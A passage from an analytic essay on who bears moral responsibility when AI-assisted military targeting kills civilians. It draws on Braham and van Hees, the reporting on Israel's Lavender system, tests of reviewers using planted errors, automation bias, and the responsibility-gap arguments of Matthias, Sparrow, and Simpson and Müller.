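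Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome regardless of what the others do. An armed force that divides decisions among several people therefore risks one or the other. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation, because a void lets culpable people escape blame altogether. But fragmentation still lets people who want to avoid blame dispute how much each feature matters.

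Braham and van Hees also argue that responsibility voids, outcomes for which nobody is responsible, are rarer than other philosophers have supposed, at least in committees. Suppose three officers vote separately on whether a site is military, whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and whether the attack is urgent. Each objects on a different question, so every question passes by two votes to one, and the panel approves an attack that all three would have refused. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that nobody is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees reply that any of the officers could have stopped the attack by voting no on all three questions. In their view, a void appears only if the officers had a moral duty to answer each question sincerely.

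Voids can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation and so sees no way to avoid contributing. Braham and van Hees consider the necessary conditions peculiar but admit that their arguments are not very convincing outside committees. They describe two friends who forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different ones. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither had a better way to make the meeting happen.

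A strike often resembles the friends' situation more than a committee vote. A developer may reasonably believe that analysts will investigate each site, while the analysts reasonably believe that the developer has tested the tool on similar buildings. The claim that voids are rare is therefore only somewhat reassuring about targeting. The claim is stronger when an investigator also considers the people who could have corrected these beliefs. If earlier strikes had revealed the same misunderstanding and the general did nothing, the general was no longer justified in believing in the system.

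### What nine contributors could foresee, change and refuse

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a work on crisis-management technology, recommends matching responsibility to each role's actual ability and authority. The table does this for the workshop strike. "Foresee" corresponds to Thompson's excuse of ignorance, while "change" and "refuse" correspond to the excuse of compulsion. The entries are assumptions about an invented case, and an investigator of a real case would need evidence for each.

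| Contributor | Could foresee | Could change | Could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Very little, without knowing what the labels were for | Their own labels | The job, at the cost of their wages |
| Developer | The kinds of site on which the tool was likely to fail | Training data, tests and on-screen warnings | To release a poorly tested version |
| Buyer | Known error rates, by asking for test results | Contract terms, including access for auditors | The purchase |
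| Officer who set the threshold | Roughly how many wrong sites each setting would let through | The threshold | To choose one without test results |
| Analyst | That two minutes would not reveal the building's use | The note attached to the entry | To pass on this entry, if superiors tolerated delay |
| Lawyer | That the file contained no check on civilian use | The legal advice and any conditions in it | To endorse the file, but perhaps not the attack itself |
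| Approver (the major) | That one image might not show who visited at night | The timing, or the evidence requested | This attack |
| Commander (the general) | That the quota would lead to hurried checks | The quota, staffing and review time | To use the tool at this pace |
| Minister | That a fast campaign with weak checks would kill civilians | Policy, funding and disclosure rules | To authorise the campaign on these terms |

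The labeller helped cause the deaths but could foresee and change almost nothing, so any responsibility assigned to the labeller would be nominal. The general could not have known that the workshop was a mistaken target, but could foresee this type of mistake and had the power to prevent it. The major had the clearest power to refuse this attack, but may have known less than the developer about how reliable a score of 87 was.

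An institution can change what its people are able to foresee. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that troops who handle an AI system should be familiar with its training so that they know how, when and how badly it may fail. A major who knew that the tool did poorly on repair shops would have had reason to ask for more evidence. Senior commanders are often further from such details. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), they may decide to deploy an opaque system with only a general understanding of what it can do. They can then foresee less about a particular strike, but they have reason to ask for test results before deployment.

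To be held responsible, a person must also have been able to refuse without unreasonable harm to themselves. Braham and van Hees do not hold a bank teller responsible for a robbery that the teller could have stopped only by seriously risking their life. An analyst who would only have received an irritated email for refusing has a much weaker excuse, and one who would have been fired falls somewhere between.

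Finding one contributor in the table at fault does not clear the others. *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups* (Himmelreich, 2023) discusses the killing of Chris Gueffroy, the last person shot at the Berlin Wall. Courts later convicted both East German soldiers and party leaders of manslaughter and murder.

### Whether software adds more than extra hands

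Armed forces divided up lethal decisions long before they used machine learning. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites a 2019 analysis in which Ekelhof found that no single person has full control at any point in the targeting cycle, even without autonomous systems. On this view, software adds contributors but doesn't change the tests for judging them. Most of the table supports that conclusion. For example, a general who sets an unrealistic quota can be judged just as easily when analysts use software to meet it.

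Machine learning makes the causal test harder to apply. In the worked example each mistake added exactly 6 points, but a trained model can blend thousands of labels so that their effects can't be separated and added up. To find out whether the labeller's mistake mattered, engineers would have to correct the labels, retrain the model and compare the results. Cooper and colleagues report that changing only the order of the training examples can produce a model that behaves differently, so a single retrained model would be weak evidence.

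Engineers could instead train many models. Suppose 18 of 20 models trained on the wrong labels list the workshop, but only 6 of 20 trained on corrected labels do. The wrong labels would then appear to raise the chance of a listing from about 30% to 90%. This would be good evidence that the labels mattered, but it would not prove that the model the air force used would have left the workshop out if it had been trained on corrected labels. The test would require the original training data and enough money for forty training runs.

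The contributors are also more scattered than in a traditional targeting staff, where most people belong to one hierarchy and know roughly what their work is for. A labeller or the maker of a general-purpose model may work for a separate company and never learn that the military uses the product. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes a similar problem with automated cars, whose makers often form networks with no clear hierarchy, so it is hard to settle in advance who is in command. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls for rules that divide the duties to prevent, detect and remedy harm between operators and designers. Responsibility could be even harder to trace in systems where several AI agents pass instructions to one another. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats this as another form of the problem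 of many hands.

These difficulties mostly concern how a particular error arose, and are much less of an obstacle to judging the people who chose to rely on the system. Before the first strike, the buyer and the general could have asked whether anyone would be able to explain a wrong score. If not, they could have demanded better records, limited the tool to less dangerous work, or done without it.

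## Testing whether the human approval was a decision

In the workshop strike a major approved the attack, so the air force can truthfully say that a human decided. But the approval looks the same in the record whether the major weighed the evidence or clicked through the last file of a long day. To find out whether the major's responsibility is genuine or only nominal, an investigator has to ask what the major could have noticed and done about it.

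### Six conditions for genuine responsibility

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz summarises what definitions of human control over weapons usually require: the operator must make an informed decision, have adequate information about the target, the system and the context, be trained, work with a tested and predictable system, and be able to intervene in time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that people must be able to contest what a system does and answer for it. These requirements reduce to six conditions that an investigator can check.

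A reviewer needs enough time for the checks that could reveal a mistake. The investigator can list those checks, time a competent analyst doing them, and compare the result with the timestamps on real approvals. The pace of a campaign is a poor substitute for this comparison. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a tempo widely cited for the American campaign in Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That is true if one person approves every strike in turn, but forty people working in parallel would have nearly an hour for each. Even a team can have less than 86 seconds per decision. Airwars reports official claims that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour and that a team of 20 using it outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to review 1,000 nominations in an hour, each nomination would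 get 72 seconds.

*Independent information* is evidence that could contradict the nomination. If software lists a man because of where his phone has been, an approver who looks at the same phone data will not discover that he gave the phone to his brother. The investigator can trace every item on the approver's screen to its origin and count how many came from outside the software and its inputs.

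The reviewer also needs to know *how often the system fails and in what kinds of cases*. Schwarz describes a neural network that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but relied on the background, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand on snow. Someone who knew this would distrust its answer for any picture with snow in it. An investigator can ask reviewers which targets the tool gets wrong and compare their answers with the tool's test results.

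*Authority to refuse* means that a refusal stops the strike. Rules and job descriptions are weak evidence of this authority. Past refusals and what happened after them are better evidence. If every rejected target went to another officer who approved it, the reviewer could do little more than delay strikes.

Someone with that authority may still be afraid to use it, so another condition is *no penalty for refusing*. The investigator can compare the appraisals and postings of officers who often refused with those of officers who rarely did, and read what superiors wrote to them about targets. Even without formal punishment, refusing is often riskier for the officer than approving, because superiors notice when a refusal lets an enemy commander escape, whereas a wrongful approval may never come to light.

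Lastly, the reviewer must have a *duty to answer afterwards* to someone who can demand reasons and act on them. To check this, the investigator can count how many past approvals the reviewer was later asked to explain.

A reviewer who had this duty but not the other five conditions is only nominally responsible, because they must answer for something they could not decide. Most of the conditions come in degrees, and all of them concern what the reviewer was able to do. So a major who had an hour but used thirty seconds is still genuinely responsible, and was also negligent. Where a condition is missing, the investigator should turn to whoever controlled it, such as the general who set the number of files per shift.

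### What an approval rate leaves out

Records of approvals and refusals are often the easiest evidence to get, but they are easy to misread. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and two reviewers go through the same list.

| | Hasty reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right targets approved, of 900 | 882 (98%) | 855 (95%) |
| Wrong targets approved, of 100 | 96 (96%) | 20 (20%) |
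| Total approved | 978 | 875 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.8% | 2.3% |

With no reviewer, 10% of the targets would have been wrong. The hasty reviewer reduces this to 9.8%, so that approval does little except put a person's name on the decision. The careful reviewer loses 27 more real targets than the hasty one but stops 76 more wrong ones.

Among the nominations, the odds of a wrong target are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Review multiplies those odds by the approval rate for wrong targets divided by the approval rate for right ones. That ratio is 96/98, or about 0.98, for the hasty reviewer and 20/95, or about 0.21, for the careful one. A reviewer who can't tell right targets from wrong ones has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however many targets they reject.

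A high approval rate by itself therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer was making decisions. The hasty reviewer approves 97.8% of all nominations. If better software were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who approved 99% of its right targets and 20% of its wrong ones would approve 98.2% of all nominations, slightly more than the hasty reviewer. Yet only 0.2% of the approved targets would be wrong. A low approval rate is no better as evidence, because someone who tossed a coin over each file from the original list would reject half of them, and 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong.

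An approval rate becomes informative when the investigator also knows how often the nominations are wrong. The hasty reviewer rejected only 22 of 1,000 nominations. Even if all 22 were wrong, the reviewer approved at least 78 of the 100 wrong targets.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

An organisation could test how a reviewer treats wrong targets by mixing files it knows to be wrong with files it knows to be right, and recording what the reviewer does with each. It needs both kinds because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

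About fifty planted errors would be enough to tell the two reviewers in the table apart. If a reviewer approves 48 of 50, their true approval rate for such errors probably lies between 86% and 99%. If they approve 10 of 50, it probably lies between 11% and 33%. With only five planted errors, these ranges would be much wider.

No file with planted errors may reach a weapon, so the safest method is to use closed cases in a separate queue that looks like the real one. The errors should resemble those the software makes, such as missing that a phone has a new owner or mistaking a workshop for a weapons store. Testers should spread the files across the shift, since reviewers may become less careful as the day goes on. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the results may overstate how careful they normally are.

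Planted errors test approvers only on mistakes the testers have thought of. To find others, a second team with plenty of time could reinvestigate a random sample of approved targets without seeing the software's score. Neither method requires much new technology. If an armed force relies on human approval as its main safeguard but has never measured how many errors its approvers catch, it has little basis for its confidence in them.

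### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The best-known dispute over human approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham published with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their similarity to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

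In earlier wars, officers who wanted to bomb a person at home first had to complete a long cross-check of evidence that the person was a senior militant, and the target lists held a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had marked someone.

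A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from a voice that the person was male. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. B. felt that a human reviewer contributed nothing to the process except "a stamp of approval".

The check did catch one type of error. Suppose 1,000 nominations include 100 wrong ones, 30 of them women. Rejecting those 30 would lower the share of wrong targets from 10% to 7.2%. But B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and checking the person's sex would miss most of those cases.

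If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. Sample size adds little uncertainty to that figure, since a random sample of 300 would measure a 90% rate to within about three and a half percentage points. More uncertainty comes from what the checkers counted as correct. They tested for affiliation with Hamas, and a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry whom he did not regard as militants. The system sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers. A checker who accepted such people as affiliated would have counted them as correct identifications, even though they might legally be civilians.

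The threshold also moved. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, under constant pressure from superiors who shouted for more. A check made at one threshold is weak evidence about the people added when it is lowered. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender in June 2026, discusses these reports in netzpolitik.org's *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026). He says the military lowered the threshold when aircraft and ammunition were available but the initial targets had run out. If so, some people became targets because there were bombs to spare, even though their own conduct had not changed.

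### Who set the limits on civilian deaths

The army, not Lavender, set the limit on how many bystanders could die. According to two of the officers, it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. One said the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so high a number. B. recalled that the limit began at 15, fell to five and then rose again. For comparison, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of Central Command.

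+972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, quotes a source who said "Nothing happens by accident" and that the army knew how many civilians a strike on a home would endanger. This makes it harder to blame the software. The 2024 report attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions", but its evidence points largely to human policies. People chose to bomb junior militants at home with their families, to use unguided bombs on them because precision weapons were expensive, and to accept a fixed number of dead neighbours and relatives. Those choices would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

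Junior officers also had some of the discretion. One officer described adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and later recognised this as a serious decision. An officer's junior rank therefore does not by itself make his responsibility nominal. This officer seems to have had more freedom to act than the reviewers who spent 20 seconds on a name.

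Several of the officers defended parts of the practice. One argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept the machine's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. That may be a good reason to let software help make the list, but it does not make the check that followed a decision. The shortage of time was also partly a choice. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people in 37 days. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list takes about 206 hours of work.

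### The Israeli military's denials and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its full statement, published in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. It denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an analyst must examine each target independently, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and that an operational commander then decides on the strike after an individual assessment of civilian harm.

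Much of this describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate, since a directive may require an independent examination while a unit under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. But the officers also said that they had permission to skip the examination and that fixed casualty limits replaced case-by-case assessment, and the military says its procedures allow neither. Its denial that AI predicts who is a militant is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, though he did not identify it as Lavender.

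Later reporting adds some support for the officers' accounts, though less than its volume suggests. The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, presents 24 anonymous military and intelligence insiders. It builds on earlier reporting by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, so it is not a fully independent check. The military objects that nobody can verify who the witnesses are, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. Abraham says several sources corroborate every key claim, according to UA.News' *NAZA premieres in Venice with Israeli military testimony*. Woodcock and Rehak also rely largely on press investigations, including Abraham's.

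Evidence from other reporters and researchers is more useful. The Jerusalem Post summarises a Washington Post investigation that found senior Israeli officers had debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied four digital tools used in Gaza, partly using material the military had apparently published online by mistake, and warned that the tools may be increasing the danger to civilians. Neither finding confirms the 20-second figure. The timestamps on the approvals could confirm it, but outsiders do not have them.

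It is also unclear whether anyone learned from the mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. According to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a later +972 investigation found that the army recorded people as terrorists if it killed them after an algorithm had marked them. The army had reportedly examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, and no senior officer had been brought to trial. This second-hand account needs confirmation, since TRT Haber belongs to Turkey's state broadcaster and the title calls the Israeli army genocidal. If it is accurate, reviewers had no way to discover their errors and little reason to expect that anyone would ask about them.

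Who is actually responsible depends on which account is true. If the officers are right, those who reviewed junior targets were only nominally responsible for many of the mistaken identities. The people who authorised the lists after one sample, moved the threshold and set the casualty limits had far more control. If the military is right, analysts had the duty and the means to examine every target, and anyone who skipped this is at fault, along with superiors who let it happen. The military's denial therefore shifts blame away from the software and the policy and towards its analysts.

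### How strongly people defer to machines

A reviewer with enough time and authority may still approve a wrong target because of automation bias. Schwarz explains this by distinguishing the fast, automatic reasoning people use for routine matters from the slower, deliberate reasoning they use for hard or unusual ones. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. Computer advice tends to encourage this, especially under time pressure, and by the fortieth file of a shift, reviewing has come to feel routine.

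Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested deference in a security setting. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Responses also depended on confidence in AI, task difficulty and whether the adviser was described as proven or still being tested.

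The participants were members of the public who faced no danger and killed nobody, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a targeting cell. Still, the pattern suggests that a short training course explaining what a tool can do, without showing its failures, might make wary officers overconfident.

Organisations can also increase or reduce deference. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, whose crews relied heavily on automatic operation, with the Navy's AEGIS, whose crews kept closer control. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. A comparison of two systems cannot isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that commanders can partly control automation bias.

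### Tracking and tracing

The six conditions concern one person at one moment. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) apply a test to the whole system of people and machines. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons.

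The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. An investigator can test this by asking whether different facts would have changed the result, for example whether a report that the workshop repaired generators would have removed it from the list. If not, the system was not tracking a morally relevant fact. The reported use of Lavender fails this test where officers lowered the threshold to keep aircraft busy, because the list then changed with the supply of bombs rather than with the evidence about each person.

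The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and to recognise that others could legitimately blame them for those effects.

Neither condition requires this person to have given the final approval. The major could press the button without meaningful control, while a general who understood the tool's failures and chose its settings might satisfy the tracing condition. That makes the theory useful for investigators, who might otherwise stop at the last human in the sequence. It also makes the tracing condition easy to satisfy on paper. An air force could train one officer thoroughly, name them as responsible, and give them no power to change anything. Tracing should therefore lead to someone who also had the authority to refuse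 and could use it without penalty.

### Whether the work erodes the judgement it needs

Schwarz doubts that these standards can be met at all. She argues that operators become part of the weapon system, which shapes what they see, how fast they act and which options occur to them. She disputes the assumption that the system is a neutral tool that leaves its user's judgement unchanged.

Schwarz supports her argument with three limits on human control. People tend to treat a machine as the expert and themselves as the novice. They cannot form a reliable picture of how it works, because its reasoning is opaque and engineers keep updating it. It also works too fast for moral reflection, while its predictions make people feel that somebody must act. Schwarz concludes that people who repeatedly approve a machine's suggestions may lose the ability to make difficult moral decisions without it. She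 still values meaningful human control as a legal demand, because it guards against removing people altogether.

If she is right, giving an approver more time may not help much, because the approver no longer knows how to use it. The argument draws on psychology and on cases such as drone warfare, but not on measurements of whether the same people's judgement declines over time. Planted errors could provide those measurements. If a reviewer approved 20% of them in the first month and 60% after a year in the same post, with no change in workload, that would be evidence of erosion. If the rate stayed flat, the worry would look weaker, at least for the skill of spotting mistakes, though a reviewer could keep that skill and still stop being troubled by the deaths.

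Some of the limits also come from choices a force can reverse. Commanders can slow the queue, rotate reviewers, and have them record a judgement before they see the machine's score. Schwarz would probably answer that armies buy these systems for their speed and will not give it up. That is a reasonable prediction about institutions, but it means that commanders choose the loss of control and should answer for it.

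### Rules that require a human

Many institutions respond to concerns about automation by requiring human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies, mostly from civilian government. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they do it badly. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem legitimate and let both the agency and the vendor blame the human when something goes wrong.

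Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the tool. An armed force could instead give the results of tests with planted errors to inspectors with security clearance. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

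The commentary in War on the Rocks recommends adding a second AI system that challenges each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. If the second system uses different data, it could give reviewers some of the independent information they lack. Otherwise it may repeat the first system's mistakes, and a tired reviewer may take the two systems' agreement as proof. The force could test whether the second system helps by running the same planted errors with and without it and comparing how often reviewers approve wrong targets.

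### People also approve human-made lists without checking

Defenders of these systems can reply that none of this is peculiar to machines. Officers approved poor target files long before software wrote them, and the arithmetic is the same whoever made the list. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) offers evidence for this view from two Dutch experiments, in which participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. A machine-made list may also be more accurate. If human analysts nominated wrong targets 20% of the time, the hasty reviewer from the table would approve a list in which 19.7% of the targets were wrong, twice the share for the software.

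The reply is right that the six conditions should also apply to human-made lists. It would be inconsistent for an inquiry to excuse an approver for trusting a colleague but condemn one for trusting equally accurate software. A lower error rate also spares people who would otherwise have died. But a lower error rate doesn't show that the approver decided anything, and software-made lists differ from human-made ones in ways that affect who can answer for them.

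One difference is volume, since human analysts could produce only so many files for a reviewer to read. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that when one attack fell through, the staff moved straight to the next because another 36,000 people were waiting. A single fault in a model can also affect thousands of nominations in the same way, whereas two analysts will make different mistakes and one may catch the other's.

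A reviewer can also question a colleague. Schwarz notes that an operator usually knows something of a human commander's background, preferences and biases, and so has grounds for challenging an order that seems unfair. Investigators have the same advantage afterwards. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, an example given in War on the Rocks, a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Such a reconstruction is much harder when the nomination came from a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

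If a major approves a target nominated by software without reading the file, it is possible that nobody has considered the evidence about that target. An analyst who had prepared the file would at least have considered the evidence and could be asked to defend the conclusion. This is the most important difference between the two cases for responsibility.

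## Deciding whether anyone is left to blame

When a major approves a target without reading the file, investigators can still ask whether the general, the developer or the officer who set the threshold was at fault. Some philosophers argue that no human could fairly be blamed for what certain machines do. If they are right, an armed force may sometimes be telling the truth when it says nobody was at fault.

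### Matthias's dilemma

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) sets out his reasoning. People are to blame for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it. A machine that learns from its surroundings will come to behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control. Nobody is then to blame for what it does, so society must either do without such machines or accept harm that nobody is to blame for.

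Whether anyone is to blame depends largely on what people must foresee. If they need to know only how often a tool fails, not which targets it will get wrong, learning machines leave far fewer responsibility gaps than Matthias thought.

### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) turned the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no malfunction and no confusion about orders. The machine acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops, but none of them justifies the killing. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it, and argues in four steps.

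1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for each death.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits a crime, the candidates are the designer, the commander and the machine.
3. None of the three can justly bear responsibility.
4. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the opening requirement as a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know why they died and who is responsible. He also argues, on practical grounds, that nobody can prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the culprits, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave a death without a culprit, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result.

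Sparrow argues that designers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned that the machine might attack the wrong people, those who sent it into battle anyway took on that risk. He adds that a machine that learns will make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

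*The commander* seems a better candidate. Sparrow accepts that commanders can answer for existing weapons, just as officers who fire artillery answer for shells that land off target. But a fully autonomous weapon would choose its own targets, and the commander's orders would influence its choices without determining them. Punishing the commander would therefore become less fair as the weapon became more autonomous.

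The machine cannot take the blame because blame makes sense only for something that people can punish, and punishment must make the offender suffer. A machine that really suffered would deserve the same concern as a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape adult control but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. An army could punish the commander anyway, but it would then be meeting its obligation to the dead by treating the commander unjustly.

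Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. It concerns machines that form and revise their own goals, and Sparrow says that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical question. According to Ukrainian investigators' description of its model, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia searched for kinds of object that someone had trained it to recognise. By Sparrow's reasoning, it is like artillery, and the people who sent it are responsible.

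### Whether every death needs a culprit

Lauwaert (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility*, objects that Sparrow's opening requirement conflicts with military theory and practice if it is meant to describe war. That objection alone would do little to weaken Sparrow's argument, because armies may fail to follow a sound moral rule. Lauwaert also rejects the requirement as a moral rule. Simpson and Müller (2015) offer the most developed alternative in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, where they argue that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly.

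The argument starts with the example of a bridge. Its *tolerance level* is how reliable it has to be, given what it costs, how useful it is and who would suffer if it failed. If the bridge collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and the inspector probably is too. If they built it properly and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

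Fewer deaths overall would not be enough to make a risk fair. Simpson and Müller show this with a population of 20 million people, drawing partly on examples from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
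| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had acted. The unequal reduction leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble the unequal reduction, with one side's soldiers facing no risk and the other side's civilians facing less than they would from a human army. They require that the weapons endanger those civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the danger be as low as technology allows.

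Simpson and Müller accept a "blameworthiness gap", in which some civilians may die without anyone being to blame. They say it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants. They think some obligations can remain even when no one is to blame. The maker of a properly tested malaria drug may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a known side effect, and an armed force could owe payment to a victim's family on the same grounds.

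A tolerance level also makes individual deaths hard to judge. Suppose regulators accept ten civilian deaths for every 1,000 combatants attacked, and a weapon causes thirty. Someone must answer for exceeding the limit, but no family can show that its relative was among the twenty extra deaths.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, objects that Simpson and Müller's reasoning about tolerance levels would excuse human soldiers too. An army could train a battalion to a higher standard and then dismiss a war crime as falling within an acceptable failure rate. But Simpson and Müller apply tolerance levels only to machines that cannot choose their own goals. For more independent machines, they blame the people who deploy them.

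Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise the more serious problem of who decides how much failure is reasonable. Engineers may honestly believe they did everything anyone could expect, while the public disagrees. For this reason, courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions. An armed force that set its own tolerance for failure could reclassify almost any wrongful death as an expected failure. The reply therefore succeeds only where an outside authority set the tolerance and tested the weapon before its use. Simpson and Müller themselves say governments have this duty and are to blame for deaths that follow if they neglect it.

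### Whether the commander lacks control

Simpson and Müller think Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted and armed children, and he is responsible for the people they killed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it is negligent, like handing a learner driver the keys and staying at home.

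*The Soldier's Share*, by Schieman, applies similar reasoning to Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His guilt did not reduce that of the superiors who kept him armed. Schieman concludes that commanders must judge whether those they send to kill, human or machine, can do so lawfully, and must restrict them accordingly. The US Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the 1970s, released a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. The mine could make mistakes, but officers chose where and when to lay it, and they were responsible for that choice.

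This reply defeats much of Sparrow's case against blaming commanders. An officer who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can keep it away from places where a bad choice would kill civilians. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable when it kills innocent people.

However, Green gave clear warnings, whereas a machine that passed demanding tests and then failed in an entirely new way would have given none. Schieman says "so much the worse for fairness" about the unfairness to commanders, but that accepts Sparrow's objection without answering it. A commander who took every reasonable precaution may still have to explain the deaths and help to prevent more, but does not deserve punishment for them.

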